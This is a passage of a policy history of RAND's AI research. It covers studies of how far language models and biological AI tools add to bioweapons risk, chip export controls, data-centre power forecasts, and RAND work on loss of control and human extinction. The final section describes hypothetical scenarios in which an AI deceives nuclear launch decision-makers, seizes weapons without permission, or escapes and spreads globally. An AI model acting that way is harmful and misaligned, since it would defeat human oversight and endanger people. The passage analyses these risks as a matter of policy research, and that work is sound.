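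Mouton and colleagues acknowledged that they needed more teams and models. They had tested planning but not laboratory work, and they had not measured how far the models were from being useful. They also considered that biological attacks may be so hard that any plan would have been poor. Only 36 of the 209,706 attacks recorded over 50 years in a global terrorism database were biological, and their median death toll was zero. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Walsh (2024) argued that RAND's study and a similar one by OpenAI were more useful as guides to better experiments than as final answers.

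The team hoped its work would inform "robust regulatory frameworks" for AI and biological threats. It described the testing that Biden's order required of companies and quoted the House Science Committee leaders' letter of December 2023 on the need for better ways to measure AI risk. RAND had worked on the order, and published a reassuring result even though an alarming one would have helped to justify it.

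*The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a December 2024 review of the evidence by other researchers, similarly concluded that public LLMs did not meaningfully increase the risk of an attack beyond what the internet already allowed. It also stressed that information does no harm until somebody makes and releases a physical agent.

### The argument over tacit knowledge

Six months later, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued in *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk* that assessments of this kind were too optimistic. (Foundation models, which include LLMs, are large models that people can adapt to many tasks.) Brent and McKelvey released a working paper in June 2025, and RAND published the final version on 31 December.

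Brent and McKelvey mainly challenged the belief that biological weapons require tacit knowledge, the skill that people gain through practice and find hard to put into words. If that belief is true, a chatbot might recite a laboratory method perfectly and still be unable to teach anyone to carry it out. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, explains how they try to divide this skill into separate abilities, such as getting materials, choosing between methods and working out what went wrong. In their account, a model can describe each of these abilities in words.

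Part of Brent and McKelvey's evidence was the case of the Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out the 2011 attacks. He had no scientific training, but he taught himself to make explosives from online sources and kept notes on the problems he met. Brent and McKelvey thought his chemistry was harder than the laboratory work that animal viruses require. They also asked three models released in 2024, from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, how to recover a known live virus from synthetic DNA. They judged that all three gave accurate guidance that would also apply to other viruses.

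The Norwegian case partly weakens their argument because the man had no AI. If a determined amateur can learn this much from the internet, tacit knowledge is a weak defence, but a chatbot may also add less than they fear. Their paper also lacks the comparison that Mouton and colleagues made between people who had a model and people who had only a search engine. It examines whether a model could explain the necessary steps correctly, whereas the 2024 study tested whether having a model improved a team's plan. A model could explain the steps correctly without improving a plan, so the two results contradict each other less than the titles suggest.

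*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a later randomised trial in which about 150 novices carried out physical laboratory tasks in mid-2025, some with access to an LLM and some without. Neither of the earlier studies had tested people in a laboratory. Frontier LLMs now beat experts on written tests of biological methods and troubleshooting, but the researchers wanted laboratory evidence because those tests do not show whether a novice can get this expertise from a model and apply it over a long, complicated task. Brent and McKelvey also criticise the existing tests, but they think the tests understate the danger because they overlook some of the help a model can give, including to people who are already skilled.

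Their remedies apply mostly to the models. They wanted tests built around the steps a real project needs, which developers could use to make a model safer before release. They also supported limiting who can use the most powerful models. In June they warned that it might already be too late for better tests to help much, and in December they wrote that "broader interventions may still be needed".

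### An index of biological AI tools

Besides chatbots, the risk comes from specialised AI tools that scientists use to design proteins, predict how a virus will mutate or plan experiments. In *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, a commentary on Trump's plan, Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security writes that LLMs mainly increase the number of people who could make a biological weapon, while some biological models could also make the worst possible weapon more harmful.

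In 2025, RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published the Global Risk Index for AI-Enabled Biological Tools. The researchers defined eight categories of tool, found 1,131 tools from 76 countries, and selected 57 that represented the most advanced work in each category (Zakaria, 2026, *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*). Most of the 57 had appeared in the 18 months before the research.

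The researchers then assessed which of each tool's capabilities could aid misuse, how mature the tool was, and how easily someone could obtain it. They also mapped the tools onto the steps leading to a weapon. A composite score determined each tool's rating.

| Rating | Tools | Share of the 57 | What the researchers advised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 13 | 23% | Treat as a high priority for reducing risk |
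| Amber | 15 | 26% | Review case by case |
| Neither | 29 | 51% | No immediate action |

The researchers deliberately picked the most advanced tools, so these percentages do not describe biological AI in general. The index is a way of deciding which tools to examine first. A red rating means that a tool deserves closer testing, but does not establish that anyone could make a weapon with it.

According to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of an international scientific review, 61.5 per cent of the red tools were fully open source, which works out at eight of the 13. The summary also says that only 3 per cent of 375 biological AI tools in a survey had any safeguards. Openness helps honest scientists, who are nearly all of the users, but it gives attackers the same access.

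Zakaria argued that policies designed for LLMs are poorly suited to these tools. Many need little computing power, so controls on advanced chips do not restrict them. They also work directly on biological sequences and structures, so training chatbots to refuse harmful requests does not help. Biden's order had partly addressed the first problem by setting a lower reporting threshold for biological models. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, a month before the release of Evo 2, which Hopkins calls the largest biological model of its time. Hopkins puts its training at 2.25 × 10²⁴ operations, about 22 times the order's biological threshold but only about a fortieth of its general one.

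The index recommended that developers and funders assess tools before building and releasing them, and that funders pay for safeguards in proportion to the risk. RAND is now turning the index into a monitoring service. According to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, the service will track new tools as they appear, publish summaries, and share the detailed assessments only with trusted governments. Developers will also get a calculator that estimates the risk of their own tool and points them to voluntary safeguards. RAND says the calculator's result will not count as a safety certificate.

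### Canary and automated laboratories

The Canary project tests general-purpose models for dangerous abilities. In October 2024, RAND's partner METR announced about $38 million in new funding through the Audacious Project, a group of philanthropic donors based at TED. About $17 million of this would support METR's own work. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), RAND focuses on whether people could misuse a model, and METR on what a model could do when acting on its own.

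The donors committed this money before the presidential election, without government involvement. In The Audacious Project's *Canary* (2024), they described the aim as "protecting humanity by monitoring AI for dangerous capabilities". RAND's *Canary* similarly refers to "a global culture of safety" and to understanding the risks of new systems before their release. It does not mention China or American leadership, so Canary is one of the clearest cases of RAND keeping a public-safety justification after January 2025.

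Nevo summarised the project's findings in his July 2026 interview with RAND. He said that models "couldn't really do much" when the work on evaluations began three years earlier, but that they could now work with cloud labs (automated laboratories that customers operate remotely) to design and make "a variety of potentially concerning products" with no human involved. He also said that models were getting closer to being able to synthesise pathogens on their own, which implies that they could not yet do so.

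If he is right, the argument over tacit knowledge becomes less important, because an attacker who can send instructions to a robot needs less hands-on skill. Cloud labs also offer some reassurance, since their owners can check who the customers are and what they are making, a safeguard that a private lab lacks.

RAND's published experiments cover smaller parts of the process. *Bridging the Digital to Physical Divide* (2026) tested eight models on designing DNA segments, working with a DNA synthesiser and writing laboratory instructions. Performance varied, but every model produced biologically coherent designs in at least some attempts. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, June 2026) reported that seven LLM agents, models that can take actions as well as answer questions, could choose specialised biological tools and begin to operate them.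 This matters for the index because a tool that once required an expert becomes more dangerous when a chatbot can run it for a beginner. But designing a pathogen with a tool is much harder than starting to use it, and Lee and colleagues called for tests of the agents' design abilities.

Researchers elsewhere have found much the same. *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*, from the nonprofit SecureBio, compared models with PhD biologists on some of the computer tasks involved. The models matched or beat the biologists where the procedure was well documented, had mixed results where the task needed creativity, and could not automate the whole process. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents the leading developers, also discusses combining agents with biological tools in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026).

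Models now do so well on older tests that their progress has become harder to measure. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many tasks are no longer useful to evaluators. Recent improvements were concentrated in difficult tasks that researchers think are relevant to real risks. This is worrying, although the link between those tasks and an actual attack is still theoretical.

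### What the Action Plan does about biology

The Trump administration accepted the basic concern. Its Action Plan warns that AI "could create new pathways for malicious actors to synthesize harmful pathogens" (quoted in CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*). The plan's main responses are screening synthetic DNA orders and CAISI's evaluations.

Hopkins traces the screening policy through three documents. Biden's 2023 executive order tied screening to federal funding, among other biosecurity measures. Trump revoked that order but restored the funding condition in Executive Order 14292, which also set a deadline of 1 August 2025 for revised screening rules. The administration's AI strategy, the Action Plan, then repeated the condition in July.

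The plan's proposal that suppliers share data addresses a gap in the Biden version. A supplier can inspect its own orders but cannot see what the same customer has bought elsewhere. Hopkins wanted an independent body to collect suspicious orders in a database that suppliers could not browse, and thought Congress would probably have to pay for it.

She urged CAISI to concentrate its testing on threats that could cause a pandemic, because running dozens of expensive tests for every kind of biological harm would be hard to sustain and might draw attention to lesser dangers. She also wanted it to offer tests to the makers of a very small number of biological models, which could easily be left out because the plan focuses on frontier developers.

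RAND's work helps identify gaps in both measures. The funding condition does not apply to private buyers without federal grants, whereas Alstott had wanted suppliers to screen all their sales. CAISI's tests are voluntary. The plan also encourages developers to release open models, and most of the tools the index rated red were already open.

### From controlling models to preparing for an outbreak

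RAND's researchers continued to recommend safeguards on AI after January 2025. Three weeks after the revocation, RAND and the Nuclear Threat Initiative held a workshop in Paris on how AI safety institutes could help manage biological risks. RAND published a report on the workshop, *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures* (2025), in September.

That same month, Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues (2025), in *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure Artificial Intelligence Development*, chose seven measures to develop first. The journal version, *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use* (2026), lists them. Several apply to the AI itself: removing dangerous information from models, filtering the inputs and outputs of biological tools, and paying people who find safety flaws. Others apply to the physical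 world, such as enforcing existing controls on materials and equipment, checking records before DNA synthesis, and watching for outbreaks.

Unlike Alstott's testimony, the list of seven measures does not include a regulator who could hold a model back. Companies can adopt filters and rewards for finding flaws by themselves. In January 2026, RAND and another organisation, Helena, held a workshop called *From Risk to Resilience*, which covered a similar range. Its 22 participants proposed measures for AI models, supply chains and gaps in governance, according to *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* (Attal-Juncqua, Tarangelo and colleagues, 2026). In August 2026, RAND published a longer plan with nine strategies for different kinds of attacker, which AInauten summarised in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*.

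CAST's work on physical biodefence goes furthest towards resilience, because it assumes that prevention has failed. *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense*, a 2025 study that RAND described in its newsletter, examines how Americans could protect themselves in a catastrophe before there was a vaccine. It considers three imaginary pathogens. A "fast" one spreads rapidly from person to person, a "silent" one spreads widely before anyone has symptoms, and a "saturating" one multiplies in the environment and threatens people, animals and plants.

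They recommended larger stockpiles of good respirators and air-cleaning equipment for the fast and silent pathogens. They also wanted a detection network that can find pathogens not specified in advance, since a silent pathogen would otherwise go unnoticed for too long. Protection would go first to the people who keep hospitals, water, power and transport running, because their absence could turn an epidemic into a wider collapse. Masks and filters would not be enough against a saturating pathogen, so they suggested more research on sealed safe zones where people could live for a long time.

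These defences would work equally well against a natural pandemic, a laboratory accident or an attack by someone who had never used AI. They do not require AI companies to cooperate, and an administration that dislikes regulation can buy them without imposing any. However, they are expensive and are used only once people are already in danger.

Like the saturating pathogen, mirror life might endanger people, animals and plants. But here CAST favors prevention, which it still pursues where it thinks prevention can work. RAND says this work is meant to help policymakers "understand and avoid the trajectories" that could lead to mirror organisms. Nobody has made one, so there is still time to prevent their creation, and preparing to live with them would be a very poor substitute.

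There is a good technical case for adding physical defences as AI improves. In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, the research organisation GovAI argues that capable coding agents weaken two of the usual safeguards, namely removing dangerous data from a model's training and teaching the model to refuse harmful requests. GovAI therefore recommends keeping these safeguards and adding mandatory DNA screening and better protection for sensitive data on pathogens. According to *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, RAND researchers also argued in August 2025 that biology currently favours the attacker. Mouton and colleagues had already raised this idea at RAND in 2024, noting that a laboratory might recreate a dangerous virus for $100,000, while a vaccine could cost more than $1 billion.

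Harvard's Belfer Center shares RAND's interest in resilience. Its report on AI and biology, *Deterrence by Resilience*, makes resilience the basis of a national strategy. The players in RAND's own pandemic exercise had also given early warning top priority.

### New models or a new president?

The stronger warnings began before Trump returned to office. In late 2024, McKelvey and another RAND researcher wrote a *Nature* commentary with three colleagues from Johns Hopkins. *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2024) said that the few tests then under way, such as one of GPT-4o at Los Alamos National Laboratory, were not enough, and urged governments to move faster. McKelvey therefore held much of his later position while Biden was president. The three models he and Brent examined also came out in 2024.

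Scientists with no stake in the American election also saw the evidence changing. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), published the month Trump was inaugurated, found that general-purpose models had improved substantially on tests of biological weapons expertise since May 2024. But it called the real-world effect unclear, partly because governments and companies keep the most important evidence secret. In 2025 the major developers released models with stronger safeguards, as BISI notes, although they had commercial reasons to present their products as safe. By July 2026, the Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) was warning that LLMs could give meaningful technical guidance throughout the process of engineering a pathogen.

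Politics would not obviously have pushed RAND in this direction. Brent and McKelvey criticised the products of three American companies while the White House wanted those companies to move faster. A researcher trying to please the administration would have had more reason to write about Chinese models or repeat the reassuring 2024 result. It did help that biology was politically safe, because the administration had included it in its own plan.

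Better models are the more convincing explanation for the difference between the two RAND papers' findings, but not the only one. Brent and McKelvey also changed the question from how much a model adds to whether its guidance is accurate, which is an easier test for a model to pass. The findings would probably still differ somewhat if both papers had tested the same models. Repeating the 2024 experiment with current models and many more teams would help separate the two effects.

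The change of president explains more about the shift in RAND's proposed remedies. Its researchers kept proposing tests and filters, but after January 2025 their biological work called less strongly for regulating AI developers, and many of the measures it proposed instead were voluntary. DNA screening is the exception. In 2023 Alstott wanted a law to require it, and the Trump administration later moved towards that position.

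## Computing power, chip exports and electricity

Training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive chips that a government can count, though controls on advanced chips do little to limit biological AI tools. RAND's researchers have treated those chips as a policy tool since at least March 2023. At first they wanted officials to know who was training dangerous models and to keep the chips from adversaries. From 2025 they wrote more about chips as the measure of America's lead over China.

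### Watching who has the chips

Jason Matheny raised AI hardware with Congress three times between March and June 2023. In March, he suggested tracking where high-performance computing hardware went and what its owners used it for (Matheny, 2023, *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*).

In *Artificial Intelligence*, his April testimony to a Senate subcommittee, Matheny (2023) combined export controls and domestic reporting in a single recommendation, which he said would keep advanced AI from "bad actors". He said the United States should restrict exports of leading chips and chip-making equipment, but license chips for harmless uses if it could throttle them remotely. It should also require American companies to report clusters of more than 1,000 AI chips, a tenth of the number Alstott suggested five months later. For the longer term, Matheny wanted research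 on controls inside the chips that would stop anyone from developing a large model without security safeguards. In a recorded overview of the testimony, he said he worried about new cyber weapons and bioweapons, most likely from models stolen from the United States or built with American chips.

RAND's president therefore saw export controls partly as a safety measure in 2023, but he was also thinking about competition. In March and April he warned that China might overtake the United States in AI. In June, in *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, Matheny (2023) told a House committee that a major AI accident could destroy the American lead, much as nuclear accidents set back nuclear power. In all three testimonies he cited a Stanford University index that ranked the United States first, and he did not use chips to measure the lead.

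*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed how the monitoring might work. Lennart Heim co-wrote it while at GovAI, before he wrote about chips for RAND. The proposal relied on the cloud companies that supply AI developers with computing power. These companies already have billing records and basic data on how customers use their hardware, from which they could probably tell whether a customer was training a large model or only running one, and how much computing the job took. They could not tell which data the customer had trained the model on, or whether the customer had tested it for dangerous abilities.

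Heim and colleagues wanted cloud companies to keep such records, verify their customers and sometimes cut off those who broke the rules, as banks do under anti-money-laundering laws. They also suggested extending Biden's order, which covered foreign customers, to American ones, so that the government could find safety risks at home.

### The AI Diffusion Framework

On 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office, the Commerce Department published a rule on where AI chips could be sent. The next day, RAND published *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, an analysis of the rule by Heim, who had joined RAND by then. In its opening, which appears in Longterm Wiki's *RAND Perspectives on AI Safety and Governance*, Heim asks how the United States and its partners can stay ahead in AI, manage security risks and let useful technology spread, all at once. The rule's approach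 was to use compute as a "strategic leverage point".

The rule sorted every country into one of three groups, as Heim explained in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*. The United States and 18 friendly countries could buy chips freely. The 18 included Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy none, as before. Nearly every other country fell into a middle group, with limits measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip.

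| Route into a middle-group country | Limit | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Small order | 1,700 H100s per buyer | Notice to the Commerce Department; does not count towards the country's cap |
| Ordinary licence | About 50,000 H100s per country until 2027 | First come, first served |
| National validated end user | Separate caps | For companies based in the middle group; a new authorisation for each country |
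| Universal validated end user | Separate caps | For companies based in the United States or a partner country; one authorisation covers the whole group |

The law firm Steptoe noted that companies in the middle group could double their volume if their government reached an agreement with Washington. A cap of 50,000 chips was generous for most countries at the time. Heim said that even the largest clusters had rarely exceeded 20,000 chips until shortly before then, although Elon Musk had just announced one of 100,000.

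Validated end users had to account for their chips twice a year, admit inspectors, and meet standards for cyber and physical security. Heim also described a way to check a chip's location remotely. Computers in known places send the chip signals, and the time each reply takes shows the farthest away the chip could be.

The rule also restricted exports of the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in Biden's reporting order. Heim said no publicly available model had yet crossed it, and that the clause was about future risk: "you might call it AGI". So officials were still using compute to identify potentially dangerous models, even in a rule that was mainly about chips and China.

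In a Lawfare podcast by Frazier, Heim and colleagues (2025), *Janet Egan and Lennart Heim on the AI Diffusion Rule*, Heim said the rule largely solved two problems with the earlier controls. Smugglers could import chips into a neighbouring country and carry them into China, and Chinese companies could use chips in foreign data centres over the internet. He had told ChinaTalk that "this rule doesn't cover" remote use, though he may have meant the earlier controls. He also liked the rule's openness. The government had previously negotiated conditions in private, as with Microsoft's plans for data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and exporters had needed a licence for each shipment.

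Heim thought the main danger was that China would sell its own chips to countries that could not get enough American ones, but he saw little sign of it yet. He found only two models trained on Huawei's chips among the roughly 250 whose hardware was recorded in a database kept by the research organisation Epoch AI. Huawei's best chip was about four years behind Nvidia's, and the company could not make enough chips to export many. Heim wanted officials to check this judgement every year. He also called export control "a blunt tool", because ordinary chips would eventually improve enough to cross any fixed threshold.

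Industry was much less happy with the rule. Dylan Patel, a chip analyst on the same ChinaTalk programme, said it would reduce Nvidia's sales, because Western countries lacked the data centres to take all the chips the company could no longer sell elsewhere. Ted Cruz, who had attacked RAND over Biden's order, said the rule might end American dominance in AI.

The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before most of its requirements took effect. This ended the caps on the middle group of countries and the new control on model weights, but not the older restrictions on China. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) advised officials to keep some version of the country groups, with better terms for India, Israel and Poland, and to do more against smuggling. It warned that tighter controls would shut American companies out of large markets.

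### Computing power as a measure of national strength

Heim made his fullest case for compute as a national advantage shortly before the withdrawal, in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025). He expected Chinese models to match American ones that year. He told officials not to panic, because the United States had roughly ten times as much computing power. (A chart with the article gives the United States 77 per cent of capacity and China 12 per cent, which is closer to six times.)

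Heim compared chips to production lines. A company with one factory can still make an excellent flagship product, but a rival with ten can make far more, spread its costs and try new designs. In the same way, China could concentrate its chips on a few important models, but it would have fewer left for experiments, competing developers and customers abroad. He described AI systems as "virtual employees" and said the number a country can run depends on how many chips it has.

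This argument changes the purpose of export controls. Matheny had wanted to keep dangerous models out of the wrong hands, and one such model could be enough to help someone build a weapon. If China can train a model as capable as America's despite the controls, the controls have not prevented that danger, even if American companies own far more chips. The controls may still limit how widely China can use AI, as Heim wanted. He thought they might also restrict training more in future, since matching a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia B200 chips could take 300,000 Huawei chips and much more energy.

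Heim criticized how both administrations had enforced the controls. The worst failure came to light in September 2024, when Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the leading maker of advanced chips, was found to have produced about 3 million chip dies for Huawei through a Chinese intermediary. Heim estimated that together they had the computing power of about 1 million H100s, or 20 times what the Diffusion Framework would have allowed a typical middle-group country. Estimates of smuggling usually ran to tens of thousands of chips, so enforcement aimed only at smugglers would have missed most of the computing power that evaded the controls.

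### Selling chips to China, or renting them

Heim counted sales of the H20 among the failures. Nvidia had designed the chip for the Chinese market to comply with earlier controls. It was well suited to running models, and Heim complained that officials had taken months to act on warnings about it. The Trump administration stopped the sales in April 2025 but reversed that decision in July.

In August, Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from China in return for export licences. Jennifer Lind, a Dartmouth political scientist, told Fortune (2025) that political whim now determined which chips China could buy, when an assessment of Chinese military power should have.

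RAND published a commentary that week saying the deal gave up leverage and proposing that the US rent chips to China instead. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, republished it as *America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China* (2025). A buyer keeps a chip for good, whereas a company that rents out computing power can end the contract. The company can also see roughly what the customer is doing, as Heim and colleagues had explained in 2024. Renting would therefore restore some of the visibility that RAND's researchers had wanted in 2023, although the commentary's stated aim was to "permanently maintain" the American edge in chips. Its publication suggests that RAND was not simply following the White House.

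The administration kept changing its policy on chip exports to China. Trump said in November 2025 that Nvidia's most advanced chips, the Blackwell series, should not go to China. The following month, the administration relaxed the controls on the H200, which is more powerful than the H20, and began to consider licences case by case. According to CSIS's *Export Controls*, some analysts feared that Nvidia would make H200s for China instead of better chips for Americans.

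In 2026 Washington turned its attention to evasion of the export controls. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) reported that the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced several export control bills in April, and that Congress was also considering the Chip Security Act, meant to stop the diversion of American chips. Checking a chip's location requires some of the same engineering as Matheny's 2023 idea of controls inside chips. But a location check shows the government only where a chip is, whereas Matheny's controls would have prevented unsafe training anywhere, including in the United States.

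The administration also moved to stop Chinese companies from obtaining advanced chips through their operations outside mainland China. *Demystifying America's Chips War With China*, an opinion article from the Daily Caller News Foundation, defends this step. According to the American Action Forum, the government has extended export controls to remote cloud services, which can give a foreign company computing power without any hardware crossing a border.

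Chinese companies were already renting large amounts of computing power when Biden left office. Patel told ChinaTalk that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other cloud companies. He added that Malaysia had gained about three gigawatts of data centre capacity in a few years, much of it for ByteDance and other Chinese companies. Controls on remote access could be compatible with RAND's rental idea, because officials could allow some rentals and refuse others. If officials refused nearly all rentals, they would limit China's computing power more but lose the information about Chinese customers that renting would provide.

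### Whether the controls backfire

Opponents argue that the controls give China a reason to build the industry that the United States wants to hold back. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) makes this case and recommends letting American companies sell in China. The CEPA think tank adds that the controls hurt American exporters, sped up Chinese innovation and left the United States open to retaliation over critical minerals.

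Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* reports that the gap between the best US and Chinese models shrank from 12–14 months to two or three, even as Washington tightened chip export controls. It also reports that in April 2026, four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, a service developers use to choose among models, were Chinese.

Supporters of export controls reply that China will pursue self-reliance whatever Americans sell it. The research firm Rhodium Group accepts that Biden's controls greatly spurred that effort, but doubts that selling the H20 could reverse it, because Beijing does not want to depend on American technology. Just Security's *Selling AI Chips Won't Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology* likewise argues that sales are unlikely to create lasting dependence. CNAS's *Scrapping AI Export Controls Is Self-Defeating* (2025) argues that the controls were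 always a "speed bump" that would slow China rather than stop it, and notes that the founder of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, called them his company's biggest constraint.

Heim predicted that the gap between models would narrow, so the narrowing does not refute him. The OpenRouter figures fit his argument less well, since he expected a shortage of chips to limit China's reach abroad. But many of the popular Chinese models have open weights, so a company elsewhere can run them on American chips, and their popularity is weak evidence of how much computing power China has. It does suggest that a country can gain influence without supplying the computing power.

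RAND researchers Daniels and Dohmen (2026) have since taken this up in *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*, which recommends stronger support for American open models and a "recalibration" of export controls to counter the influence China hopes to gain by spreading its technology. The objection about self-reliance is harder to settle, because nobody can observe how fast China's chip industry would have grown without the controls. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) credits the controls with giving the United States a commanding lead in some respects but says the lead may not last.

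### Power for the data centres

A lead in chips is useful only if there is enough electricity to run them. In January 2025, RAND published a forecast of how much power AI data centres might need worldwide if the supply of AI chips kept growing exponentially. They could need 10 gigawatts (GW) of extra capacity in 2025, more than Utah's total capacity, and 68 GW in total by 2027 and 327 GW by 2030. According to TweakTown's *Future AI data center capacity could require 10 gigawatts by 2025*, RAND warned that slow permits and power shortages could drive American companies abroad, and that the country would then lose its competitive advantage and face greater security risks.

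The 2030 figure depends heavily on the assumption about chips. Demand would have to grow by almost 70 per cent a year to rise from 68 GW to 327 GW in three years. Epoch AI and EPRI, an electricity research institute, later estimated American AI capacity at about 5 GW and forecast that it could exceed 50 GW by 2030, according to Modern Power Systems. RAND's figure covers the whole world, so the two forecasts are not directly comparable. But if the United States kept the 77 per cent share in Heim's chart, RAND's forecast would imply about 250 GW of American demand, roughly five times the 50 GW in the later forecast.

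Overestimating demand can be expensive. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article "Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact" (2026) describes a public power agency in Washington State that planned five nuclear plants based on past growth. Demand fell far short of the forecast after the energy shocks of the 1970s, and the agency completed only one plant. Some customers in the region are still paying for reactors that never produced electricity.

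RAND's next major study, *Expanding U.S. Net Available Power Capacity by 2030*, looked for ways to get more power from the American grid. Ismael Arciniegas Rueda and six colleagues reviewed the literature, consulted experts and identified 66 barriers to doing so, which RAND groups into four kinds: slow permitting, a costly and inefficient process for connecting to the grid, underused transmission lines, and too few sources of supplemental power. The researchers recommended faster federal permitting, more transparency, incentives for equipment that lets existing lines carry more, and backup generators that do not run on diesel.

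They estimated that these changes could unlock between 92 and 297 GW by 2030. Even the low figure exceeds the 50 GW that Epoch AI and EPRI forecast, though AI would have to share the new capacity with homes and other industries. But the low figure is little more than a third of the 250 GW implied by RAND's own forecast. The case for urgency therefore depends on which demand forecast is right.

Some of the proposed reforms need no new power plants. In a September commentary, RAND (2025) recommended moving the readiest projects to the front of the queue for grid connections and letting new projects use existing plants' spare connection rights. Of the sites assessed in another paper, the most feasible was the Rockport power plant in Indiana, which could provide an estimated 4.2 GW, about what Epoch AI and EPRI expect a single leading training run to need by 2030.

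This work fits the Action Plan more closely than anything else RAND has written about frontier AI. The plan's infrastructure pillar also calls for faster permits and a stronger grid. The site study shares the plan's language in its title, *Accelerating Large-Scale Grid Infrastructure Projects to Win the AI Race*. RAND was still promoting the barriers study in June 2026 with a research summary, *What Is Blocking U.S. Power Expansion for AI* (RAND, 2026).

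RAND does not mention catastrophic risk from AI in its summaries of the forecast or the barriers study. It describes the hazard as a shortage of electricity and the remedies as permits, power lines and generators, so the electricity work is a new subject rather than a reframing of RAND's earlier work on safety. The change of president does not fully explain this new subject. RAND published the forecast in the month Trump took office, so most of the research must have been done before then, and Biden had signed his own order on building AI data centres on 14 January.

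More electricity would still affect the dangers Matheny described in 2023, because it would let companies train larger models sooner, leaving less time to develop the tests and safeguards he had asked for.

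## Loss of control and human extinction

In 2025, after Trump revoked Biden's order, RAND published a study of whether AI could kill every human being, a report on emergency planning for a loss of control, and a paper on how to fight an AI that had already spread around the world. RAND's researchers kept studying the hazard even though CAST has no research area named for it and Trump's AI policy put dominance first. Their remedies changed more, as they wrote less about holding back dangerous models and more about what to do if one escapes.

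### What RAND's experts thought in 2024

In March 2024, RAND asked five of its experts whether AI was an existential risk, usually meaning a threat to humanity's survival. They disagreed about which danger mattered most, according to The Debrief's *Navigating Humanity's Greatest Challenge Yet*. In RAND's newsletter about the discussion, Benjamin Boudreaux, who works on ethics and emerging technology, compared AI to climate change and said it could be "a slow-moving catastrophe" that weakens institutions and people's ability to live meaningful lives. Jonathan Welburn worried most that AI would make inequality worse.

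Neither danger requires an AI to disobey anyone. RAND therefore had no single view of existential risk under Biden, so a sceptical paper from one of its researchers in 2025 does not by itself show that the organisation's position had changed.

Other work from 2024 was closer to the usual fear about AI. In May, RAND added the *Science* paper *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress* (2024) to its list of research. The paper warned of "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems" and said that safety research was lagging. On 31 October, five days before the presidential election, RAND publicised *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024), a study of six threats that could set back civilisation or end it. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) wrote the study because a 2022 law gave the Secretary of Homeland Security duties concerning such risks. AI was one of the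 six threats, and part of the AI chapter covered "global human disempowerment", in which people survive but no longer run the world.

Boudreaux co-wrote the study with many others, including Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon, who later wrote RAND's best-known work on AI and extinction.

### How an AI might kill everyone

Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, wrote *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025) as lead author with Lathrop and Moon. He described the project in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, where he admitted that pandemics and nuclear war seemed more real to him than "AI doom". The three researchers tried to disprove their starting hypothesis, which was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity" because people are too numerous, adaptable and widely scattered.

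Vermeer's team worked out what an AI would physically have to do to cause human extinction, but did not estimate the probability of it happening. Forecasters often put the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 between 0 and 10 per cent, but Vermeer doubted that such figures help anyone make policy. The team asked whether an AI could succeed, leaving aside whether it would ever try. They counted only the death of every human being as extinction, so a war that destroyed civilisation but left some survivors did not qualify.

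The team looked first at nuclear war. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report on three ways AI might cause one: a government could give AI a part in decisions to launch, an AI could deceive the people who make those decisions, or it could take control of the weapons without permission. But even if an AI fired all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, Vermeer thought some people would survive. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the usable farmland.

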